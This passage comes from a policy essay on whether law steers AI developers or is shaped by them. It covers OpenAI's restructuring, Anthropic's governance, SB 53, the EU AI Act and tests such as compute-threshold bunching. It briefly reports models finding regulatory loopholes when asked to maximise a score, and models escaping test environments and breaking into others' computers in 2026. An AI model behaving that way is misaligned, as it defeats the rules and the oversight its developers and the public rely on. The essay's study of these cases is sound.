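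The 61% figure comes from one fairly small model whose weights anyone can download, although some commentators have treated it as a finding about frontier models. Four other small, downloadable models trained in the same way scored between 46% and 52%. The Qwen model that scored 61% reached 53.75% without the extra training, when the researchers sampled the same total number of plans from it. Most of its ability therefore predated that training, perhaps because its original training data covered these well-known loopholes. The experiment was also entirely simulated, so it doesn't show that the plans would hold up in a real court.

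Two other results matter more for deterrence. When Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties in the simulations by up to twenty, the model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of them. Becker's condition helps explain why, since a company that uses a genuine loophole breaks no rule and so faces no penalty, however large the fine. The models often refused direct requests to find loopholes but almost never refused when asked to maximise a score. A company could therefore ask an AI for the cheapest way to comply and receive a loophole that nobody had meant to look for.

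Legislators can use the same technique to test draft rules before they take effect. Liu and colleagues suggest doing so and having experts check the results. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) proposes a similar approach for tax law and shows in a worked example that software can expose a loophole. The main obstacle was that language models were still too unreliable at translating legal rules into formal logic.

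Testing a draft would probably catch many obvious gaps, but not all of them. When Liu and colleagues extended five of the simulations to 100 rounds, the model kept finding new loopholes, because many patches banned a plan as worded but left the underlying trick available. A broad duty, such as one to assess and reduce serious risks, gives a company fewer specific terms to exploit. But someone still has to decide what counts as an adequate assessment, and a company that can influence that decision may not need a loophole.

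## The view that law and industry shape each other

Supporters of the mutual-shaping view hold that law creates the market in which companies build AI, and that companies then help decide what the law requires. They think there is no general answer to whether law or industry moves first, because each keeps changing the other. Supporters of the reactive and steering views treat the two as separate forces and ask which one moves first.

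### How law makes an asset valuable

In *Empire of Law*, the opening chapter of *The Code of Capital* (2019), the legal scholar Katharina Pistor argues that capital is made from an asset and a legal code. The asset can be land, software, a promise of payment or an idea for a drug. Lawyers turn it into capital by applying contract law, property rights, collateral, trusts, company law and bankruptcy law.

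Legal coding can give the holder of an asset four advantages. Priority ranks the holder's claim above other people's claims to the same asset. Durability makes that priority last over time, and universality makes it apply in other places. Convertibility lets holders exchange their claims for state money when they fear a loss.

OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft show how this works in AI. According to Fortune (2025), the terms the two companies announced in October 2025 let Microsoft keep rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030, or until someone verifies that OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence, if that happens sooner. The methods are know-how that anyone could use after learning it, but the contract makes them something one company can license to another for a limited time.

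Pistor stresses that private lawyers do most of this work, often choosing whichever country's law suits their client, and that they need only one state willing to enforce the result. States can also take legal protection away. Rural land in Britain had long had more durable protection than other assets, but it lost that privilege in the late nineteenth century.

Julie Cohen, a law professor at Georgetown University, makes a related argument about the information economy in *Between Truth and Power* (2019). According to a review in the online journal Jotwell, the book shows how companies use legal rights, duties and immunities to build platform businesses, and rejects the idea that law necessarily lags behind technology. Cohen also argues that law helps to produce the information economy and "is transforming in fundamental ways" itself, according to a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center.

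### Immunity and the internet companies

*How Law Made Silicon Valley* (Chander, 2014) offers more concrete evidence that law can make an industry. In the 1990s, the US Congress and courts greatly reduced websites' risk of being held liable for what their users posted or copied. The main statutes were section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998.

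Chander asks readers to imagine investors in 2005 deciding whether to put $100 million into an unprofitable site where millions of people share photos and videos. If copyright owners could sue the site for its users' copying, or if it had to check every post as a publisher would, the whole investment might be spent on damages and legal fees. American law removed much of that risk, so start-ups could raise money before they had profits.

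Companies in other countries faced stricter rules. Google and Yahoo put their search servers outside Japan because they worried that Japanese copyright law made search engines illegal. A Japanese computer science professor told his students to publish their software abroad.

These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of law, because the United States also had more venture capital and a huge domestic market. Amazon and Yahoo started before Congress passed either statute. Chander accepts that culture and economic conditions matter too, and he discloses that Google, which benefited from these laws, helped fund his research. The Japanese servers are harder to explain by such differences, since the same companies used the same technology and changed only where they ran it.

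### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In Delaware the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit, so OpenAI's choice meant that the attorney general would represent everyone.

In 2024 OpenAI planned a restructuring that would have ended its nonprofit's oversight of the business. Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review that October, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI changed the plan after she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed the company. Under the revised plan, the nonprofit would control a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Jennings announced on 28 October 2025 that she would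 not object.

She obtained several conditions. The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The nonprofit's safety and security committee can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.

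The California Attorney General (2025) secured many of the same terms and some others in a signed agreement. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's control or mission, or to a move of either headquarters out of California. The attorney general can hire experts to review such a change at the nonprofit's expense. A San Francisco court would settle any dispute, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent.

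This is good evidence that law can change a developer's plan before it takes effect, without a fine or a judgment, but weaker evidence that law changes the models. According to the agreement, the committee's authority comes from a September 2024 board resolution, so the attorneys general preserved the power to halt a release rather than creating it. The California agreement adds a requirement that OpenAI notify the attorney general before materially changing that authority.

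Critics doubt that OpenAI's nonprofit will use its powers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The agreement with the attorneys general may also change. One scholar told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if the company asked them to modify it should the structure make it hard to sell shares to the public at a reasonable price.

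The attorneys general also had this leverage only because OpenAI had chosen to be a nonprofit. A developer that started as an ordinary company could have reorganised without their review, so the case does not amount to a structural constraint.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic was never a nonprofit, and it designed its own controls. Its outside lawyers explained part of the design in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trust is a group of outside experts that can elect most of the company's board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public, describes five classes of stock.

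| Class | Main holders | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on a few matters only |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% on most matters |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |
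| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds the only share | Elects a majority of the board |

Only class A and N shares carry a financial stake in Anthropic, so the co-founders can give away nearly all their wealth in the company and keep their votes. The founders' special share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The trust's share does not expire, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

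In Pistor's terms, Anthropic's lawyers used company and trust law to make the founders' control durable. Delaware law let them separate voting rights from financial stakes. Securities law required Anthropic to disclose the arrangement, but the Securities and Exchange Commission does not approve or reject it on its merits.

The law does place one duty on the company itself. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. This duty leaves the directors a lot of discretion. The share structure protects them equally from investors who want faster releases and investors who want more caution.

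It also does not remove the pressure from rivals. Mowshowitz reads the filing as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its competitors unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. If so, the founders could still feel pressure to hurry even if they could outvote all the public shareholders.

### How companies' habits become the legal standard

Companies can influence a law after it passes as well as before. The sociologist Lauren Edelman explained how in her theory of legal endogeneity, set out at length in *Working Law* (2016). She calls a law endogenous when its meaning comes partly from the organisations it is supposed to regulate.

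Edelman's main example was employment discrimination. In 1964 Congress banned discrimination at work but did not spell out what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded with visible structures, such as written policies, training and complaint offices. These spread as personnel managers and lawyers recommended them to one another as protection against lawsuits. Judges first mentioned the structures in their rulings, then treated them as relevant, and eventually accepted them as evidence that an employer had treated people fairly, often without asking whether they worked. Edelman and her colleagues studied about 1,000 federal rulings from 1965 to 1999 and found that this deference grew over time.

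A similar process may have begun in AI. Several developers published safety policies before any American law required them, and California's SB 53 then made the practice compulsory. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it noted that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted approaches similar to its own, and added, "Now all covered models will be legally held to this standard." Edelman's theory also predicts that officials will come to accept a published policy as sufficient without checking whether it affects what the company builds.

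A law that copies existing practice can still matter. Anthropic argued that without SB 53, developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety programmes. If so, the statute might change nothing when it takes effect but constrain a company three years later, when competition is fiercer.

The EU has left companies even more room to define compliance. The AI Act sets broad requirements for AI systems, and European standards bodies translate them into technical specifications. Nannini, Smith and colleagues found in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) that most of these standards were still confidential drafts in early 2026. The AI Office had published no guidance specifically on AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using other software. Companies, in much the same position as employers after 1964, had to rely on the Act's wording and their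 own judgment, informed partly by what industry published about the state of the art.

### Postponing rules and overriding them

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. It would postpone the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the deadline would move from August 2027 to August 2028. The EU later adopted the amendment to the AI Act that PISM attributes to American pressure.

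Besides lobbying, late technical standards could also plausibly explain the delay. Nannini and colleagues report that the standards bodies had fallen behind and were aiming to finish in the last quarter of 2026, after the original deadline for high-risk systems. Without the standards, companies would have had to comply with requirements that nobody had yet put into technical terms. The postponement also did little to help frontier developers as such, since enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2026.

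In the United States, the main fight has been over pre-emption, the use of federal law to override state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Trump has also urged Congress to pre-empt the states.

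The bills of 2026 paired pre-emption with federal safety rules. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would override state laws on frontier AI, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and require outside evaluators to assess developers. In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on another bill. Sources told Gold that the Senate bill was the only viable option before 2027 (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026).

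AI companies have not lobbied as a bloc. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's donation with the $125 million that a rival political group, Leading the Future, planned to spend on candidates who favour lighter regulation. Anthropic supported an AI safety bill in Massachusetts, while OpenAI objected to the bill's AI provisions, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Their lobbying has had mixed results. California's governor vetoed a stricter safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024 after much of the industry opposed it, but the Senate's vote on pre-emption went against companies that wanted a single national rule.

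### Anthropic's draft bill

On 10 June 2026, Anthropic asked Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Reuters, *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*, 2026). On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would override state laws on frontier AI, and critics did not consider it rigorous.

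The draft bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

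In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) explains why this would be difficult. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or outside evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

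Developers would also have to be evaluated by outside firms, which they could pay as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft sets no licensing requirements for these firms. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects the firms to compete by offering the least demanding audit at the lowest price. Hadfield's plan for private regulators tries to prevent this with the threat of losing a licence, which Anthropic's draft does not include.

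An Anthropic spokesperson defended the substance of the bill, telling Politico that it contained "sensible policies" the company had been advocating since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). After several days of criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on pre-emption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other objections.

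Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself after the Trump administration targeted it. That may be right, but the text alone cannot establish the motive. The text does show how rules can pass back and forth between companies and legislatures. California wrote developers' existing safety practices into SB 53. In the policy framework behind the draft, Anthropic (2026) then recommended a definition of catastrophic risk in line with SB 53's, and the resulting federal bill would override SB 53.

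Companies can also improve a law by contributing knowledge that legislators lack. Hashim, though a critic, says the draft is better than the FRONTIER Act on developers' security, models that escape containment and the risks of automating AI research. A frontier developer has direct experience of all of these. Its expertise is much less relevant to whether a judge should defer to the Commerce Department or whether evaluators need licences. Those provisions determine how much power the government has over Anthropic, so the company's advice on them deserves more suspicion.

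### Can the view be proved wrong?

The mutual-shaping view risks explaining every outcome. If every company relies on contracts and property rights, then law "shapes" AI whether developers speed up, slow down or ignore regulators. Chander anticipated this objection and made a more specific claim, that American authorities deliberately reduced internet companies' legal risks while those in other technologically advanced countries did not. That claim would have been wrong if Japanese law had been just as lenient, or if companies had ignored the difference.

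The claim about AI can be tested in the same way once it separates law that enables from law that constrains. Enabling law gives a developer a new option or makes an existing one safer, as trade-secret law does for a company that wants to sell access to a model without revealing how it works. Constraining law removes an option or makes it more expensive. A single legal form can do both, as OpenAI's nonprofit status did when it gave the organisation a way to organise and raise donations in 2015 and, nine years later, gave two attorneys general a say in its future.

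If enabling law matters, developers should move money, staff or servers towards places that offer better legal protection, as Google and Yahoo did in Japan. Similar investment under very different laws would count against the claim. Even strong evidence of such moves would not show that law limits developers, which requires evidence of a plan that a developer dropped or changed because of the law. OpenAI's first restructuring plan is an example, though it concerned who would control the company, not what it would build.

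Testing the claim that companies shape the law requires a record of what they asked for and what they got. Anthropic's leaked draft shows what the company asked for in federal legislation. If Congress requires the government to go to court before blocking a model and does not require evaluators to be licensed, the company's influence will be a plausible explanation. If Congress instead requires licenses and lets an agency block models without going to court, Anthropic will have lost on the two provisions that its critics attacked most.

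## How to test the claim

Supporters of any of the three views can explain almost any single event after it happens. If a developer releases a model late in Europe, one observer credits the AI Act, another blames a shortage of chips, and a third asks which companies helped write the rule. Testing the views requires finding situations where they lead to different predictions, and recording those predictions before looking at the cases.

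### What each view predicts

| | Reactive view | Steering view | Mutual-shaping view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of changes in conduct | After a product, harm or scandal, usually once an authority has acted | Once a law passes or seems likely to, before any enforcement | Companies adopt a practice, lawmakers copy it, and companies then adjust to the text |
| Differences between jurisdictions | Small, because the same technology and competitors are everywhere | Developers are more careful where the law is stricter, or everywhere if separate versions cost too much | Investment moves towards helpful laws, and rules resemble what influential companies asked for |
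| Behaviour near thresholds | Developers ignore the line | Developers stop just short of the line, or change their practices on crossing it | Companies help to choose the line, and it moves when they object |
| Conduct when enforcement is weak | Developers soon do whatever competition rewards | Developers keep complying while they expect enforcement later | Developers follow the industry's own reading of the rule |
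| Conduct after repeal | Almost nothing changes | Developers gradually drop the practice | The practice survives where contracts, auditors and customers depend on it |

Some of these predictions overlap. If developers keep publishing safety policies after a legislature repeals the duty to do so, the law may never have mattered, as the reactive view implies, or it may have created a habit that continued without it. Knowing when developers began publishing helps distinguish these explanations. The law probably mattered a good deal if they started when it took effect, and little if they were already doing so.

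If Congress overrode California's SB 53, that would be a test of this kind, but a poor one, because the federal bills under discussion would impose their own safety duties.

The prediction about weak enforcement needs a time limit. Otherwise a supporter of the steering view can always say that developers still expect the regulator to start enforcing the law more strictly. Three years is a reasonable limit for frontier AI, since a developer will have replaced its models several times by then.

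### Why counting fines misleads

A law may produce no fines because every developer complies or because nobody enforces it. The number of fines is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many developers broke the law.

A count of zero fines can have other causes. The law may not apply to the conduct at all. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that this was the case with an incident at OpenAI. A company may also give way during informal talks, before a fine is needed.

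A high count is just as ambiguous. Five fines in a year could mean that five developers broke the rules and the authority caught them all, or that it caught one violation in a hundred. Tax offices address this by auditing some returns at random to estimate how many people cheat. There are so few frontier developers that a regulator could inspect every one.

SB 53 partly does this. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe it as a law meant to produce evidence for later policy. Companies design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies can check the companies' claims. The number of claims officials checked and the share that proved true would be much more informative than the number of fines.

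### How much a piece of evidence should count

Bayes' rule gives a way to compare weak evidence with strong evidence. Start with the odds that law constrains a developer, meaning the probability that it does divided by the probability that it does not. Then multiply by a ratio:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if law constrains ÷ probability of the evidence if it does not)

The probabilities in this example are assumptions, chosen to show the method and not estimated from any data.

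| Evidence | Probability if law constrains | Probability if it does not | Ratio | Belief that law constrains, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine in the first year | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.14 | 53% |
| A delay in one jurisdiction that internal documents attribute to law | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 83% |
| Both, if independent | 0.40 | 0.07 | 5.71 | 85% |

A year without fines is likely whether or not law constrains developers, so it barely changes the odds. If law does constrain them, there are few violations to punish, and if it doesn't, regulators are still hiring staff and writing letters. It would take about twelve such years, each independent of the others, to change the odds as much as the one documented delay does.

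Here, "independent" means that under either hypothesis, the delay does not change the probability of a fine. This assumption is doubtful, because a company that postponed a model to comply has given the regulator less to punish. But it has little effect on the answer, which falls only from 85% to 83% even if the absence of a fine adds no evidence once the delay is known.

The 0.1 matters far more. It is the chance of finding such a delay, and documents that cite the law as the cause, when law was not the real reason. Companies sometimes have a motive to blame regulators, such as when a product is late for embarrassing technical reasons or when they are lobbying against the rule. If that chance is 0.3, the ratio falls from 5 to about 1.7, and the two pieces of evidence together give a probability of only about 66%.

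Finding no such delay is also evidence if the searcher had access to the developer's files. With the original figures, someone who had full access and found no delay should lower their belief from 50% to about 36%, while someone who had no access should leave it at 50%.

### Comparing jurisdictions before and after a rule

One common method is to compare a place that adopted a rule with a similar place that did not. Suppose, using invented figures, that before a European rule took effect, developers released new models in the EU an average of ten days after the United States, and in Japan five days after. Once the rule applies, the average delay is forty days in the EU and fifteen in Japan. The European delay has grown by thirty days and the Japanese delay by ten, so the estimated effect of the rule is twenty days. Subtracting the Japanese change removes the effect of anything that slowed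 releases abroad in general, such as a shortage of servers. The estimate is right only if the European delay would have grown by the same ten days without the rule.

The main weakness is that a law can affect the comparison group. If a developer holds back a model worldwide until its European paperwork is ready, the gap between Europe and the United States stays at ten days. An analyst would then miss the Brussels effect at its strongest, concluding that the rule had little or no effect when it had delayed the model for everybody.

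Comparisons between American states have a similar problem. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois have all enacted rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say that California's law inspired the other two, so the three states are not independent experiments. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while California's SB 53 varies the deadline by severity. But a company that must report an incident to New York within 72 hours has little reason to delay reporting it to California.

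### Event studies around enforcement dates

In finance, an event study compares a company's share price just after an announcement with the price expected without it. An analyst could apply the same method to developers' conduct by counting the safety documents they publish each month, or the features they withhold from European users, and looking for a jump when a rule begins to apply.

The AI Act can help test the claim because its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 and the power to enforce them began a year later. If the duties alone influence developers, their conduct should change around the first date, but if only the threat of punishment does, most of the change should come around the second. A change that follows a scandal rather than either date would favour the reactive view.

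This method's main weakness is that companies knew both dates well in advance. A developer that spent eighteen months preparing may show no jump. Unexpected events, such as a court ruling or a governor's veto that nobody predicted, are better tests because companies could not have prepared for them.

A change may also coincide with enforcement by chance, since developers release models and revise policies all the time. In two years of monthly data, the largest change would fall in the enforcement month by chance about one time in 24, or 4%. If the analyst also accepts the month before and the month after, the chance triples to 12.5%. The analyst should therefore choose the window before seeing the data.

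### Internal documents and court disclosure

The most direct method is to reconstruct a decision from the company's own records. The best evidence would be a memo written before the decision that names the rule, describes what the company would do without it, and recommends something different. An email sent after the decision is weaker evidence, and a press statement is weaker still. Some records can also show that a rule was not the reason for a decision, because nobody who took part had heard of it.

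The main weakness is access, because companies rarely publish such records voluntarily. Lawsuits can force sued companies to hand over documents, but only those relevant to the dispute. Courts also generally protect confidential legal advice, which is the most likely place to find an explanation of how a law changed a plan.

Outside evaluators can learn more, within limits. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's assessment, but METR kept the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the full evidence might not have settled the matter.

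Access may improve. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to take in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. They will verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor the pace of development. For this test, someone would still have to ask them to record when a legal duty changed a plan.

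### Clustering just below a compute threshold

When a rule starts at a fixed number, people who want to avoid it often stop just short, which economists call bunching. *Searching for Smurfs* (2023), which tests whether money launderers know the sums that set off a bank's alerts, explains the usual method. The analyst uses cases too far from the line for the rule to matter to estimate how many would fall near the line without the rule, then counts how many more there are just below the line than estimated.

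This test assumes that people adjust their numbers in only one direction and by a limited amount. It also assumes that the distribution would be smooth across the line without the rule, so that a sudden pile there can be attributed to the rule.

*Discretion at the Margin* (2026) found an example in Colombian public procurement, where a contract's estimated value helps determine how officials must award it. The number of contracts was flat or fell smoothly until about 5% below each threshold, then rose sharply, and dropped steeply just above it. The surplus below the threshold for small purchases was 49,631 contracts, or 86% of all contracts in the last 5%. About a quarter of the surplus was exactly at the threshold, which the law allows.

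Frontier AI has two obvious legal thresholds to examine. The EU places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26. The definition published by the California Department of Technology counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the training into stages. A developer whose model exceeds California's threshold has to publish a transparency report for each new model, according to the National Law Review, and the most demanding duties apply if its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million.

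Developers usually keep secret how much computation they use to train their models. In a partial exception on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, stated in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had used under 10^26 operations. His colleague Sam McCandlish confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

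This doesn't show that Anthropic was avoiding California's law. A developer trying to avoid it would normally use as much computing as it could without crossing the threshold, so its models would bunch just below 10^26 operations, say between 9 × 10^25 and 10^26. But "most under 10^26" also describes models spread evenly between 10^25 and 10^26, which wouldn't be suspicious. Kaplan also says that many of the models used considerably less, which is evidence against bunching.

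Anthropic also had little to gain by staying under 10^26. Once a company has trained one model above that threshold, it counts as a frontier developer, and keeping its next model below the threshold mainly spares it from publishing a transparency report for that model. A model below 10^26 but above the EU's threshold would still face the EU's duties. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion, pointed out that "most" does not rule out the largest Claude models having used more.

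Anthropic has also asked for a lower threshold. Since June, it has recommended applying rules to large developers' models from 10^25 operations, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers because he believes it trains more efficiently. A company staying below a threshold to avoid regulation would be unlikely to ask lawmakers to lower it, although the request doesn't constrain the company unless they agree.

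### Separating law from efficiency

Better training methods could put models below California's threshold without anyone thinking about the law. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) builds a common scale for comparing models that took different tests, and estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that needed 3 × 10^26 operations one year, three times the threshold, would need only 5 × 10^25 the next, or half the threshold.

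Efficiency lets a developer use less computing but doesn't explain why it would, since it could use the savings to train a stronger model instead. It might choose a smaller model because that is cheaper to run for customers, or because its researchers need the chips for experiments. These motives have nothing to do with California either, but they show up differently in a company's budgets.

Several kinds of data would help to tell the explanations apart:

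- **Exact totals.** Avoidance should leave a pile just below 10^26 and a gap just above it. Efficiency should leave a smooth spread.
- **A moving line.** If California changed its threshold, developers who were avoiding it would move with it, while efficient training would carry on as before. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition.
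- **Capability for the computing used.** On a common scale like that of Ho and colleagues, a model that its developer stopped early to stay under the line should be weaker than the developer's other models would suggest. An efficient model should be as strong as expected, or stronger.
- **Training plans.** A plan for 2 × 10^26 operations that the developer cut to 9 × 10^25 after reading the statute would be strong evidence of avoidance, particularly if the chips were available.

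Checking whether a cluster moves with the legal threshold is probably the best of these tests, because few other explanations predict that it would. The Colombian thresholds differed between public bodies and from year to year, and the study measured each contract against the threshold that applied to it.

The data aren't public yet, and outside estimates are too rough to replace them. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models each took about 3 × 10^26 operations. After Kaplan's disclosure, he reworked his figures to allow for the possibility that the true number was a quarter of that. An error that large would hide any cluster of models within 5% of the threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, says developers are less likely to document models that used less computing, so the public record is thinner below the threshold, where the cluster should be.

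In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log the chips, hours, model and data involved in every computing job, and let auditors check the logs. They designed this to verify a slowdown in AI research, but the same logs would show how much computing went into each model. They think extra safeguards could limit errors to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If a single model's total were off by that much, a pile as narrow as Colombia's would still be hard to see.

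There are also few models to study. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will have crossed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. That is far fewer than the tens of thousands of contracts in Colombia, and most of those models will be far from the threshold. Lawmakers may also change the threshold for their own reasons. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats a threshold as a first filter for deciding which models need closer scrutiny, and recommends that regulators update it as the technology changes.

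For now, Kaplan's figures are better evidence about efficiency than about law. They would help with the clustering test if Anthropic and its rivals published a total for each model.

### A record sheet for each case

Different kinds of cases are easier to compare if the analyst records the same facts about each. One example is OpenAI's restructuring, which the attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed.

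| Entry | What to record | OpenAI's restructuring |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | The law and the duty it imposes | Delaware and California nonprofit law |
| Stage of development | The point between raising money and public use at which the law had its effect | Raising money |
| Trigger | What prompted the authority, court or company to act | A plan to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business |
| Delay from conduct to action | The time from the start of the conduct to the first official step | None, because the review began before the plan took effect |
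| Power used | Informal talks, a demand for documents, an order, a fine or a lawsuit | Review and negotiation, backed by the power to object |
| Change in conduct | What the company did differently from its earlier plan | The nonprofit kept control |
| How far and how long it held | Which companies and places the change reached, and whether it lasted | One company, with a California agreement that ends only if both sides consent |
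| Best rival explanation | The most plausible reason other than law | Public criticism of the plan |

The delay depends on when the conduct began, which is often debatable. Italy's data-protection authority acted within months of ChatGPT's launch, but OpenAI had gathered the training data long before the launch. Recording both the launch date and the date of data collection avoids having to choose between them.

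Looking at what triggered a law helps to separate reactive law from structural constraint. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes the state's proposal for emergency shutdown powers, which followed dozens of incidents in which AI models had escaped their testing environments. The proposal is a reaction to those incidents, even though the powers could constrain developers in advance if the legislature adopted them.

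The rival explanation is the entry most open to bias. Ideally, someone who doubts that law mattered would write it, and a second person would code the case without seeing the first person's answers. The choice of cases can also bias the result, since a collection of famous cases of companies changing course will make law look powerful and a collection of scandals will make it look useless. It is safer to start from a list of rules and fill in a sheet for each, even when the entry for a change in conduct is "none".

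### Results that would count against each view

The reactive view would be seriously weakened if at least two frontier developers had changed what they trained, or when they released it, because of a duty that no authority had yet enforced against anyone. A single case might only show that one company was unusually cautious. Documents from the time would have to name the duty, and the rival explanation for the changes would have to be weak. It would also count against the view if a developer never trained a planned model because a government refused a chip licence, since the law would have had its effect before there was any product to react to.

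The steering view would look weaker if, by August 2029, three years after enforcement of the EU's general-purpose AI rules began, evaluators with good access to several developers had found no plan that those rules changed. It would also look weaker if developers under a strict rule behaved just like comparable developers outside its reach, provided the rule had not spread to the others. Evidence that companies regularly consult their lawyers only after finishing a model would also count against it.

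The mutual-shaping view makes two claims, that law creates the market and that companies help decide what the law requires, and each can fail separately. The first would be weaker if investment did not vary with legal protection. The second would lose support if legislators repeatedly rejected the provisions that companies fought hardest for, and if regulators and courts refused to accept common industry practice as proof of compliance. If companies still changed their models to comply with the resulting rules, that would be evidence for the steering view instead.

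## Does the law reach work inside the laboratory? The EU AI Act and the AI break-ins of 2026

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them, and that year offers a fairly clean test of whether law steers developers in advance. The Act also exempts research and testing before release, which may leave a gap. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during testing. If the exemption covers those tests, the Act applies to a model only after its developer has made most of the important choices.

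### Duties that begin before release

Article 53 of the Act applies to almost every company that develops a general-purpose model and offers it in the EU. The company must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information about the model to businesses that build on it, adopt a policy for obeying EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. A company that kept good records could meet most of these duties after training.

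Article 55 requires more of providers whose models carry systemic risk, meaning a danger of large-scale harm. The Act presumes this risk once training has used more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission counts loss of control, cyberattacks and help with chemical or biological weapons among these risks. The provider must test the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, and must assess and reduce the risks. It must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" and protect the model and its hardware from intruders. Some of this work is of little use unless it starts before release. For example, a thief can copy a model's weights as soon as they exist.

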